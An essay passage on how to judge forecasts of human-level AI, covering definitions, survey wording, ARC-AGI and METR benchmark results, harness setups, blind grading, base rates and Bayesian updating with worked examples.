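Suppose that by 2029 a system on sale does every desk job better than nearly all professionals, except that it translates novels woodenly. It fails the LEAP definition, because literary translation is an occupation. It could pass Legg's, because most people can't translate a novel at all. Hassabis would want to know whether it can invent theories, and ARC Prize would want to know how much practice it needed. The system counts as human-level AI if the term means a system that can do *nearly* all the cognitive work of a skilled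 person. Two people who had forecast human-level AI for 2029 and 2045 might find that they had never disagreed about this system, only about the definition.

The definitions also differ in how easy they are to apply. LEAP's is the most detailed, but no one could examine every occupation, so the panel will settle the question by majority vote. Hassabis's proposed test would give a clear result but would be hard to run properly, since a single 1920s physics textbook in the training data would spoil it.

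A summary can change even a detailed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's article on the spring 2026 survey gives the panel's full definition in the text, but a footnote describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote requires beating the top performer, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. But it requires this only on "the vast majority" of tasks, which is easier than 90% of them in every occupation, so someone who copied only the footnote would record a forecast about a different system.

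### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's first survey, in 2025, shows how a question can mislead even people who read it carefully. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI wrote prize-worthy novels and did years of research in days or weeks. The institute then asked experts what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

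Two experts can both answer 23% and still disagree about how likely rapid progress is. One is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will, which gives an expected vote share of 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost sure that the candidate will win.

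Readers pointed out the problem in November 2025. One of the researchers at first defended the wording, arguing that asking people to predict a panel's later judgement was an established method. By early December the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The same readers objected that even in the slowest option, "slow progress", AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The researcher who had defended the wording, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so someone who expected less could still choose "slow". That is a reasonable answer, but anyone who saw only the label in a headline would not know how much progress it included. The researcher also said that some people thought in 2025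 that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The panel's later question about AGI avoids the main error because it is directly about the probability that a majority will agree AGI exists. The result can still mislead, because the median year of 2050 applies only if a majority agrees before 2100. With an 80% chance of that, the forecast probability of a majority by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates the forecast.

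The form of the answer sometimes matters more than anything the forecaster knows. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, people who gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the institute asked for odds of one in some number, and listed the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. A new forecast can be fairly compared with an old one only if both answer the same question in the same form.

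### A forecast that leaned on ARC-AGI

In April 2025 a contributor to an online forum predicted that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI, and that it would "still not be imminent". The first of more than a dozen reasons was that the best AI models did badly on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, puzzle tests that the contributor described as easy for people and deliberately set as a low bar for machines. The contributor listed several models scoring zero on ARC-AGI-2, which had been released a few weeks earlier, and a couple of newer ones scoring below 5%.

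In the discussion under the post, the author also said how to interpret later scores. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 would show incremental progress toward AGI, but even 100% would not show that a system was AGI. Scores that stayed low for several years would show slow progress or none. Few people who argue about AI commit themselves this clearly, and the commitment makes this case unusually easy to judge.

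| When | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Under 5% | Not yet released | Not yet released |
| December 2025 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Not yet released | Not yet released |
| May 2026 | – | 0.43% (GPT-5.5) | – |
| July 2026 | 92.5% (GPT-5.6) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6) | – |
| September 2026 | 95.0% (GPT-6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
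| November 2026 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The December 2025 score is the highest ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model by then. The later ARC-AGI-2 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026, fourteen months after the post. The sources for ARC-AGI-3 are ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* for May and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for September, and Faisal for November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup, higher than any OpenAI model.

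The author should therefore concede that the low scores of 2025 were a poor guide to what was coming. By the author's own rule, the new scores show progress toward AGI, and they came quickly. Two people in the discussion deserve credit for warning of this. One argued that designers pick puzzles that current models fail, so low scores just after a test's release mean little. The other guessed that models might jump to very high scores within a generation or two.

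The author had also argued that a model with real general ability shouldn't need special training for the puzzles. That objection still partly applies to the contest entries. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard using an open model and four modest graphics processors, but it needed a lot of engineering specific to these tests. A tiny model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the same leaderboard, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Outsiders also can't see how many similar puzzles the large companies used in training.

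ARC-AGI-3 makes the objection harder to defend. Its games come without instructions or a stated goal, yet general-purpose models went from under 1% to 62.7% on the standard setup within six months of its launch. ARC Prize also had to withdraw its own prediction that an AI would need many more actions than a person even when it solved a game. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize published that result alongside its earlier prediction.

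The author need not concede that AGI exists, because the author said in advance that no score on these puzzles could show it. ARC Prize agrees, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. The scores also don't refute the other reasons in the post, such as AI's small effect on productivity statistics or slow progress in robotics, which need to be checked separately against current evidence. But the overall forecast rested partly on the puzzles, so the author should be less confident in it than in April 2025, unless something else has raised that confidence.

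The forecast also needs a resolution criterion for "imminent". For example, the author could say now that AGI will count as imminent if most LEAP panelists expect it within three years. The author hoped that believers in short timelines would do some soul-searching if 2030 came without AGI, and the ARC-AGI scores are a good occasion for the author to do the same now.

### Giving people the same test

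ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which doesn't mean that an ordinary person would solve them all, though it can sound that way beside a model's 62.7%. For the older ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, explains that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and that at least two people solved each puzzle in the final set. So a puzzle that two people solved and eight failed could still count as solvable by humans. If every puzzle were like that, people would score 20% on average, though the test would still count as 100% solvable by humans.

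The typical person also scores well below 100% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the official records of people's games that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The test rewards players for using few actions, and the standard is the median number of actions among people who *completed* the level. On a level where most people gave up, the standard therefore comes from the few who finished. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the records.

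A fair evaluator reports both the best and the typical human result, then uses the one that fits the claim. The best result is the right comparison for "No person could do this", while "This system could do an ordinary clerk's job" calls for an ordinary clerk's work, errors included. When the translator from earlier judges a machine's translation of a novel, she can mix in two or three human translations of the same chapters and mark them all by the same rules. If the human versions fail for "losing the author's voice", her rule may be at fault.

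### Lack of ability or a bad setup

Animal researchers learned long ago that an animal may fail a test only because the test is unsuitable. The magazine Asterisk reports that gibbons seemed unable to use tools because experimenters laid the tools on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poor at picking things up from a flat surface. When experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Elephants at first failed to recognise themselves in mirrors because the mirrors were too small.

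GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games. OpenAI looked at its attempts and found two causes in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

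When ARC Prize tests a model on both its standard and adapted setups, it now reports both results. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The adapted setup uses the memory features that the model's maker designed. The choice of setup can affect the score more than reasoning effort does. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort.

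ARC Prize argues that a true AGI should manage with the standard setup, and using the same interface for everyone makes it easier to compare companies. But human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, while a model on the standard setup keeps only what it wrote in its notes. The adapted score is therefore a fairer measure of whether a machine can learn such games at all. To measure progress from one model to the next, both models' scores have to come from the same setup.

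Many journalists broke that last rule in September by comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup with its predecessor's 7.8% on the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. It gives the proper comparison, on the standard setup, as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous gain. The mistake is easy to repeat because the ARC-AGI-3 column in ARC Prize's list of results doesn't show which setup was used, and its figures for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 match different setups.

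Enthusiasts can also misuse the distinction by claiming after any failure that a better setup would have fixed it. They should name the change and predict the new score before trying it, as OpenAI could have done with its two settings. They should also account for what the new setup adds. If a harness supplies a maze-solving program that someone wrote for the test, the score no longer shows that the model could have written one.

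### Hiding who did the work

The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until investigators found that he was reading the questioner's face and posture. His owner sincerely believed the horse could do arithmetic. The usual remedy is to make sure that nobody in the room knows the answer. Similarly, people who grade AI should not know whether a person or a machine did the work.

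The experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans on labelled creative writing, described earlier, are a strong reason to hide the label rather than ask graders to be fair. In one, 1,342 Americans each read a poem by ChatGPT. The researchers told some that ChatGPT had written it and others that a poet had. Both groups read the same poems, but those who knew the truth gave lower marks for quality, creativity and enjoyment.

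In a later experiment, researchers asked some of 3,590 readers to judge a text's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. Both groups rated texts lower when they were labeled as AI-written, and by about the same amount. Having people first read an article about AI's impressive abilities didn't reduce this penalty, and giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased it. So a grader who knows that a machine did the work probably won't correct for the label by resolving to be objective.

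The effect doesn't always appear. In an experiment with 2,755 readers, the label made no significant difference to marks for quality or creativity. In another, readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read a further sample, and the label didn't change how many did. All the experiments used creative writing, and a label might matter less when someone is marking a tax return. But hiding the label takes little effort, and it works equally well against bias in the machine's favor.

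Graders may recognise a machine's work even with the name removed. In Cun and colleagues' study, at least nine in ten of the Chinese students could tell which passage the chatbot had written. An organiser can give all the work the same formatting and layout and mix in several human pieces. Afterwards, graders can write down who they think did each piece. If they guess no better than chance, the grading was blind. Otherwise, the organiser should report how well they guessed, and can check whether the pieces graders attributed to a machine got lower marks, regardless of who wrote them.

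### Leaked questions and lucky runs

A model may have seen a test's questions during training, in which case a high score reflects memory more than skill. ARC Prize guards against this by keeping some of its puzzles private. When it tests a commercial model, it has to send private puzzles to the company's computers, so it requires the company to agree not to keep them. It calls that set "semi-private" because some puzzles may still leak.

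ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private sets. In ARC-AGI-2 the two sets are about equally hard, so someone who has trained on the public puzzles should do noticeably better on them. ARC Prize accepts a new score from an outside team only if the two results differ by no more than three percentage points. In ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so it expects a higher score on the semi-private ones and allows a gap of fifteen points.

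Anyone can use the same idea. The translator could choose a novel that came out last month and has no translation yet. A teacher could take an old exam question and change the numbers, names and setting. If the system gets the published version right and the altered one wrong, it probably memorized the answer.

Repeated attempts can also inflate a score. A system that passes a test 30% of the time has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing at least once in five tries. Reporting only the success would make an unreliable system look competent, especially beside a person who had one try. The tester should fix the number of attempts beforehand and report them all.

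Published figures often show only a favourable case. According to TNW, OpenAI changed five of the scores in its GPT-6 announcement after publishing it. One rival's result on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. Another score doubled because it came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. A specialist told Fortune that late changes are normal, since companies are still adjusting models and tests in the hours before a launch. Whatever the reason for the changes, anyone who wants to cite a score next year should save the page and note its date.

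The best model can be far from typical too. ARC Prize's list has ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 systems since June 2026. The best scored 100%, but the median was only about 10%. That median is rough because the list includes small, cheap models and mixes setups. It still matters to a business owner who reads that "AI" can now learn unfamiliar games and then buys one of the cheap models.

Even on the same setup, GPT-6 Astra's standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its reasoning effort, and it did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so luck may explain some of this variation. Its testing policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every Astra run it reported cost more, up to $49,791. Reports should list the cost next to the score, particularly for anyone who uses a definition like LEAP's that limits cost.

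### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems because it uses human effort as its scale. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take, or estimates the time where it can't do that. It then runs an AI model on each task several times and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

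The curve is P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where P(t) is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half whatever b is. A hypothetical model with h = 16 hours and b = 2/3 would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of 2 hours, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about a minute. It would still complete one in five tasks that take a person 128 hours.

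One model can therefore have a time horizon of 16 hours, 2 hours or one minute, depending on the required success rate. An enthusiast will quote 16 hours and a sceptic one minute. The right success rate depends on the task. If a failed attempt matters little and someone can check the result quickly, 50% may be enough. Even 80% is too low for a task where nobody will notice an error until it has done harm.

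The published figures show the same gap. METR's headline figure of about a week is for 50% success. At 80% success, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the institute's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That doubling in eighteen days came from one new model, so it shouldn't be taken as a rate of progress. These figures are also out of date, because METR has since tested newer models on longer tasks.

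A time horizon of a week refers to the time a person would need, though people often take it to mean how long the AI works. The model may finish in an hour. A model with that time horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a week, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while an employee's week includes unclear requests, colleagues and work that started months ago. The people who set the times are usually new to the project. Someone who knows it well might need much less time, which would give the same model a shorter time horizon.

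The longest time horizons are the least certain, as the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. A forecast about time horizons should therefore state the success rate, the version of the task set and which figure counts, such as METR's central estimate. Otherwise two people could look at the same chart in 2028 and both claim to have been right.

### Developers who felt faster

People can use AI every day and still misjudge what it can do. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use AI.

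So they misjudged the effect on their own work by about 39 percentage points and got its direction wrong. They may have felt faster because typing less is pleasant, or because they didn't notice the time they spent waiting for the AI and correcting it. Whatever the cause, claims like "it has doubled my output" or "it only slows me down" are weak evidence unless the person has timed the work.

The trial was small, and the plausible range for the slowdown ran from about 2% to 39%. It tested only whether the tools of early 2025 helped experts on code they already knew, not whether they would help a beginner or what an AI could do alone. Sceptics who still cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI in general are citing a result about tools that companies replaced long ago.

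METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Returning programmers from the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR decided to redesign the experiment.

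## Setting a starting probability and updating it

A fair test result can change someone's credence in human-level AI, but they need a starting credence first. The two number theorists who read Alpöge's announcement agreed about the evidence, but their credences were still far apart at the end of the afternoon because they had started far apart. People usually set a starting credence either from a base rate, which is how often comparable changes have happened before, or by measuring how fast AI is improving and extrapolating the trend. In late 2026, these methods give such different answers that people can get almost any forecast they like by choosing the method that produces it.

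### Williams's default scepticism

Two days after the announcement, Williams described what he calls the superintelligence perspective. Its supporters expect AI to do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. They think this will quickly produce systems far better than the most capable people at almost every cognitive task. They expect these systems to transform the world soon afterwards, perhaps making a century of technological progress in a decade. By contrast, electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

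One of his reasons for doubt is that such a large and fast transformation would be unprecedented. This reason requires no knowledge of AI, and it leads him to start with a low probability and ask for extraordinary evidence before raising it.

Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly, that superintelligence will be patchier and weaker, and that society will change more gradually than the believers expect. These arguments challenge the speed and scale of the changes believers predict, but not their direction. He also knows of no conclusive argument against the believers, so he thinks sceptics must allow that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

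His distinction matters when choosing a starting probability. The rarity of historical upheavals is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the world economy by 2030. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a machine will be able to do an accountant's job by then, since machines have taken over skilled tasks many times without an upheaval. A sceptic who uses a low probability of upheaval as the probability of human-level AI confuses two claims. An enthusiast makes the same kind of mistake by treating the statement that believers are right about the direction as support for a particular date.

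### Choosing a base rate

The base rate for human-level AI within ten years depends on what you compare it with, as these rough figures show.

| Comparison | Record | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Upheavals as large as farming and industry | 2 in about 12,000 years | 0.2% |
| A research field, founded in 1956, that hasn't reached its main goal | No success in 70 years | 12% |
| Technologies that changed most industries, such as steam, electricity, engines and computers | 4 in about 250 years | 15% |
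| AI's own trends, if they reach human level within ten years | Slower, on trend and faster all equally likely | 67% |

The 12% comes from a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If a project has failed for n years, the rule gives it a 1 in n + 2 chance of succeeding in the next year. After 70 years of failure, the chance is 1 in 72 for the next year and 10 in 81, or about 12%, for the next ten years.

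The highest figure in the table is more than 300 times the lowest, although each comparison is defensible. People can therefore choose the comparison that suits their hopes or fears without saying anything false, or even noticing that they made a choice. Someone who dreads human-level AI can choose farming and industry and feel that they are taking the long view, while someone who longs for it can choose the trend and feel that they are following the data.

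The same thing can happen within a single comparison. In the discussion of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, one commenter set a low probability for superintelligence in the near future by considering all the decades when it might arrive. Spreading credence evenly over the decades up to the year 3000 gives each about 1%, while stopping at 2100 gives each about 14%. The answer therefore depends on the choice of end date, which has nothing to do with AI.

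Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that choices like these explain much of the disagreement about whether AI will transform society. They say the two camps disagree less about the technology than about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and how technology develops over the long term. Temperament may also play a part. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributes his fears about AI to being "mildly depressed".

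Writing down several base rates makes a preference for one of them easier to see. If only one of four comparisons gives the number a person had in mind, they have to explain why it deserves more weight than the rest. Averaging doesn't settle the matter, because the plain average of the four figures is 24%, while averaging the odds geometrically gives about 9%. It helps to choose the weights before calculating the average, and to test each comparison on a past case. In 1760, someone using the comparison with great upheavals would have given the industrial revolution almost no chance, but the same comparison would also have led people to doubt many predictions that turned out to be false.

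### Extending a trend

A measured trend can give some reason to expect a result before anyone knows how to achieve it. Some people object that nobody can forecast an invention they don't know how to make. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls the claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless", because nobody can specify the operations that would build such a machine. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) compares her argument to the writer Nassim Taleb's remark that a Stone Age planner who could foresee the wheel would already know how to build one. He replies that, by this standard, nobody could ever have expected any invention.

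It is harder to say how much reason there is. The 67% in the table comes from an argument on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog. One participant pointed out that extending trends had worked well for computer chips, American economic output and solar panels. If AI progress is equally likely to be slower than its trend, on trend or faster, the chance of AGI within five to ten years is about two-thirds. A critic answered that another AI winter or a financial collapse could add decades. Someone else replied that predictions that a trend will end have a worse record than predictions that it will continue, although every trend ends eventually.

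The weak point of the two-thirds argument is that it divides the possibilities into three equal parts. If you split "slower" into "a bit slower" and "much slower", and again treat all the possibilities as equally likely, you get 50%.

People have both overestimated and underestimated how long a trend would last. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal production doubled, and extended the pattern to technology and then to thought. Fisher and Severini report that he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* recalls the opposite mistake. OpenAI had written in 2018 that the computing power used to train leading models was doubling every 3.4 months. Some people calculated that a training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, concluded that the trend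 could not continue and predicted an AI winter. The true doubling time was probably six to ten months, so the trend could last much longer than they thought.

A forecaster who measures the right trend can still miss a change in its slope. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent progress looked faster, and her 80th percentile at 40 hours. Seven weeks later she thought her software forecasts already looked much too conservative. By November METR's figure was about a week (40 working hours), though METR had added longer tasks by then.

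A forecaster also has to know what point on the trend line would count as arrival. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what time horizon AI would need to replace a company's human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI revenue. Using several trends has the same benefit as using several base rates, because a forecaster who reports only the one that suits them has to leave out the others deliberately.

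### Bayes' rule with odds

Once someone has a starting probability, they can update it with a short calculation. The odds on a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a credence of 20% means odds of 1:4. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true.

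Suppose that in January 2026 a reader gives a 20% probability to the view that AI progress is fast, which he defines as AI doing most AI research by the end of 2028. He calls everything else the slow view. He also writes down a 30% chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem during 2026 if the fast view is right, and a 3% chance if the slow view is right. If AI does solve one that year, the likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 3 = 10. His odds for the fast view go from 1:4 to 10:4, and his probability rises to 10/14, or about 71%.

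Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so the proof would have had the same effect if he had written 3% and 0.3%. If he had written 60% and 50%, the ratio would have been 1.2 and his credence would have risen only to 23%, however astonishing he found the proof. People who skip this step tend to update on how impressive an event is, when they should update on how much more likely it was under one view than the other.

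The two number theorists agreed on a likelihood ratio of 50 but not on a starting probability. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) sees this kind of agreement as one of the great benefits of science. She argues that people will never agree on subtle questions about starting probabilities, but they can agree on "where the giant likelihood ratios lie".

Under this rule, each year that passes without human-level AI is evidence for the sceptics, but usually weak evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* uses the example of whether sending Ukraine new weapons might provoke Russia into using a nuclear one. One theory gives each new weapon a 2% chance of doing so, and a rival theory gives it no chance. Someone who starts with even odds and then sees three new weapons arrive without a nuclear strike should lower the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. Similarly,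 if the fast view gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in a given year and the slow view gave it 2%, a year without it would lower the fast view from 50% to about 48%.

### Successes with a common cause

The reader's event happened twice in 2026. Williams mentions that a computer-checked proof of one Millennium Prize Problem came in September, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the reader multiplied his odds by 10 again, they would be 100:4 and his credence would be 96%.

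That would be a mistake, because the two proofs share a cause. Once a model could solve one famous problem in a form that a computer can check, a second solution became much more likely on either view. The reader has to estimate how probable the second proof was on each view, *given the first*. If he decides on 60% on the fast view and 40% on the slow one, the ratio is only 1.5, so his odds are 15:4 and his credence is 79%.

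Reports can also share a cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and Williams's article all discuss evidence that AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. All three rely on the same METR investigation, though someone who read them in November could easily have felt that the case was building. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If METR's estimate is badly wrong, all three articles lose this support.

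Forecasters can count one event several times within a single update. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 for several reasons. They had added new models to their data, including Claude Opus 4.6. They had shortened their estimate of how long time horizons take to double, partly because of the new models. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought full automation required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

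One model therefore contributed to three of the changes. That may be legitimate, since a model's score on METR's tasks and its usefulness in practice are different evidence. But they overlap, and a forecaster can check for this by considering one reason alone, then asking how much each of the others adds.

### Failures that nobody announces

Companies announce the famous problems their models solve but seldom list the ones their models tried and failed to solve. Anthropic's account of Claude's unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August was an exception.

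Suppose the reader learns that a company had tried ten problems, any of which would have made headlines if solved. For simplicity, assume that the outcomes were independent and that each problem had a 30% chance of being solved on the fast view and a 3% chance on the slow view. The probability of at least one announced success is then 97% on the fast view and 26% on the slow view. Seeing an announcement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, not 10, and raises the reader's probability for the fast view from 20% to only 48%.

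If he then learns that the other nine attempts failed, his credence should drop to about 12%, lower than where he started. On the fast view, he would expect about three successes in ten, so only one is evidence against that view. The same headline can justify a credence of 71%, 48% or 12%, depending on what he knows about the attempts behind it.

A reader who mostly follows AI's critics has the opposite problem, because critics report the blunders and leave out the thousands of dull successes. Either reader can correct for this by asking how the news reached them and what they would have heard if the result had been different.

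### Updates you could have predicted

Before 2026 began, the reader could have worked out how the year was likely to change his mind. He gave the proof an overall probability of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.084. His probability for the fast view would rise from 20% to 71% if the proof came and fall to about 15% if it didn't. So he should have been 92% confident that he would end the year slightly less convinced of the fast view.

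His two possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, average to 0.084 × 0.714 + 0.916 × 0.153 = 0.20, which is where he started. This always holds, by the same coherence rule that the translator applied to her beliefs about novels. A rational person may be able to predict which way their next update will probably go, but the average change they expect is zero, because the small likely change and the large unlikely one cancel out. If the changes don't cancel out, the person already has a reason to change their mind.

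In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, noticed that people often break this rule when they think about AI. They become far more worried that AI will cause a catastrophe when a new model comes out, even though they had expected it to be about that good. Carlsmith himself had a similar reaction when he read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated village and held a Valentine's Day party. It made the idea that we live in a simulation feel more plausible to him, although a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he'd see something like this experiment.

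Carlsmith's explanation is that people can accept a forecast in words while still feeling that it isn't real. He compares them to young soldiers who would agree, if asked, that the trenches will be horrible, but don't feel it until they arrive.

His main example uses GPT-6, then an imaginary future model. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, you'll put the chance of AI doom (an existential catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals) at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your credence in doom today should then be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. But because GPT-6 is far away and feels abstract, you might guess that you'd put doom at only 20% if GPT-6 were scary smart, and so report 18% today.

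The mistake could cost you money. You might agree to sell a bet that pays $100 if doom happens for $30 if GPT-6 turns out alarmingly smart, because you expect the bet to be worth only $20 to you by then. If GPT-6 does turn out that smart and you find that you value the bet at $50, you lose $20 by your own estimate when you sell.

Carlsmith found the same fault in his own work. In a report on AI risk, he had put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5% and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Since nearly all the risk came from such systems, he was committed to a probability of doom of only about 8% if they arrived (0.05 ÷ 0.65). When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more scared than an 8% risk would warrant, so he decided that his 5% had been too low.

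The rule also means that a credence can never have more than a 1 in x chance of growing x times larger. If today's credence is 1%, the chance that it will ever reach 10% can't exceed one in ten, because otherwise those cases alone would pull the average above 1%. This severely constrains dismissive people. Carlsmith mentions a sceptic who once put the risk of doom at one in five million. That person has to be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would raise that estimate to one in 500.

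In a 2023 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, Carlsmith asked sceptics to imagine a future model solving Millennium Prize Problems and to say how probable that was. AI has now solved one, the Riemann hypothesis, so people can check their answers. Suppose someone in 2023 thought there was a 0.1% chance of human-level AI by 2035 and a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. If the Riemann proof has raised their estimate for human-level AI to 20%, that estimate should have been at least 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% in 2023. Either they didn't really believe the 0.1% figure, or the proof has alarmed them more than it should.

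Anyone can run the same check on the future. Someone might put the probability of human-level AI by 2032 at 10%, and the probability that models will complete tasks that take a person a month by the end of 2027 at 70%. When they imagine seeing that 2027 result, they realise they would then raise the 10% to 40%. Their estimate today should therefore be at least 28% (70% of 40%). To be consistent, they have to change one of the three numbers, though not necessarily the 10%.

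This exercise works only if the future reaction is the better guide, which isn't always true. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying. They know that a crash will seem much more likely once the plane takes off, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now. People can also react too weakly up close. When a machine does something they had feared, their daily life hasn't changed, so the event seems too ordinary to be what they feared. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because that self will have seen more evidence, but he says this is a judgement call.

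It can be reasonable to expect your estimate to rise. Carlsmith uses an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are on a boat on a river. You think there's an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. Most likely you will see no sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks human-level AI is probable but probably safe may likewise expect to grow more worried as it approaches, and then relieved. But they should expect only a modest rise, like the two percentage points in the boat example, and a jump to 50% would mean they hadn't really believed the danger was only 10% if human-level AI arrived.

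Regular swings in a forecast are suspect too. The discussion of his essay includes a calculation about someone who expects their probability to go from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise can be at most 2/3 likely and each fall at most 7/8, so all ten cycles together can be at most about 0.5% likely. If a person's forecast rises with every product launch and falls with every bad week on the stock market, it probably reflects their mood.

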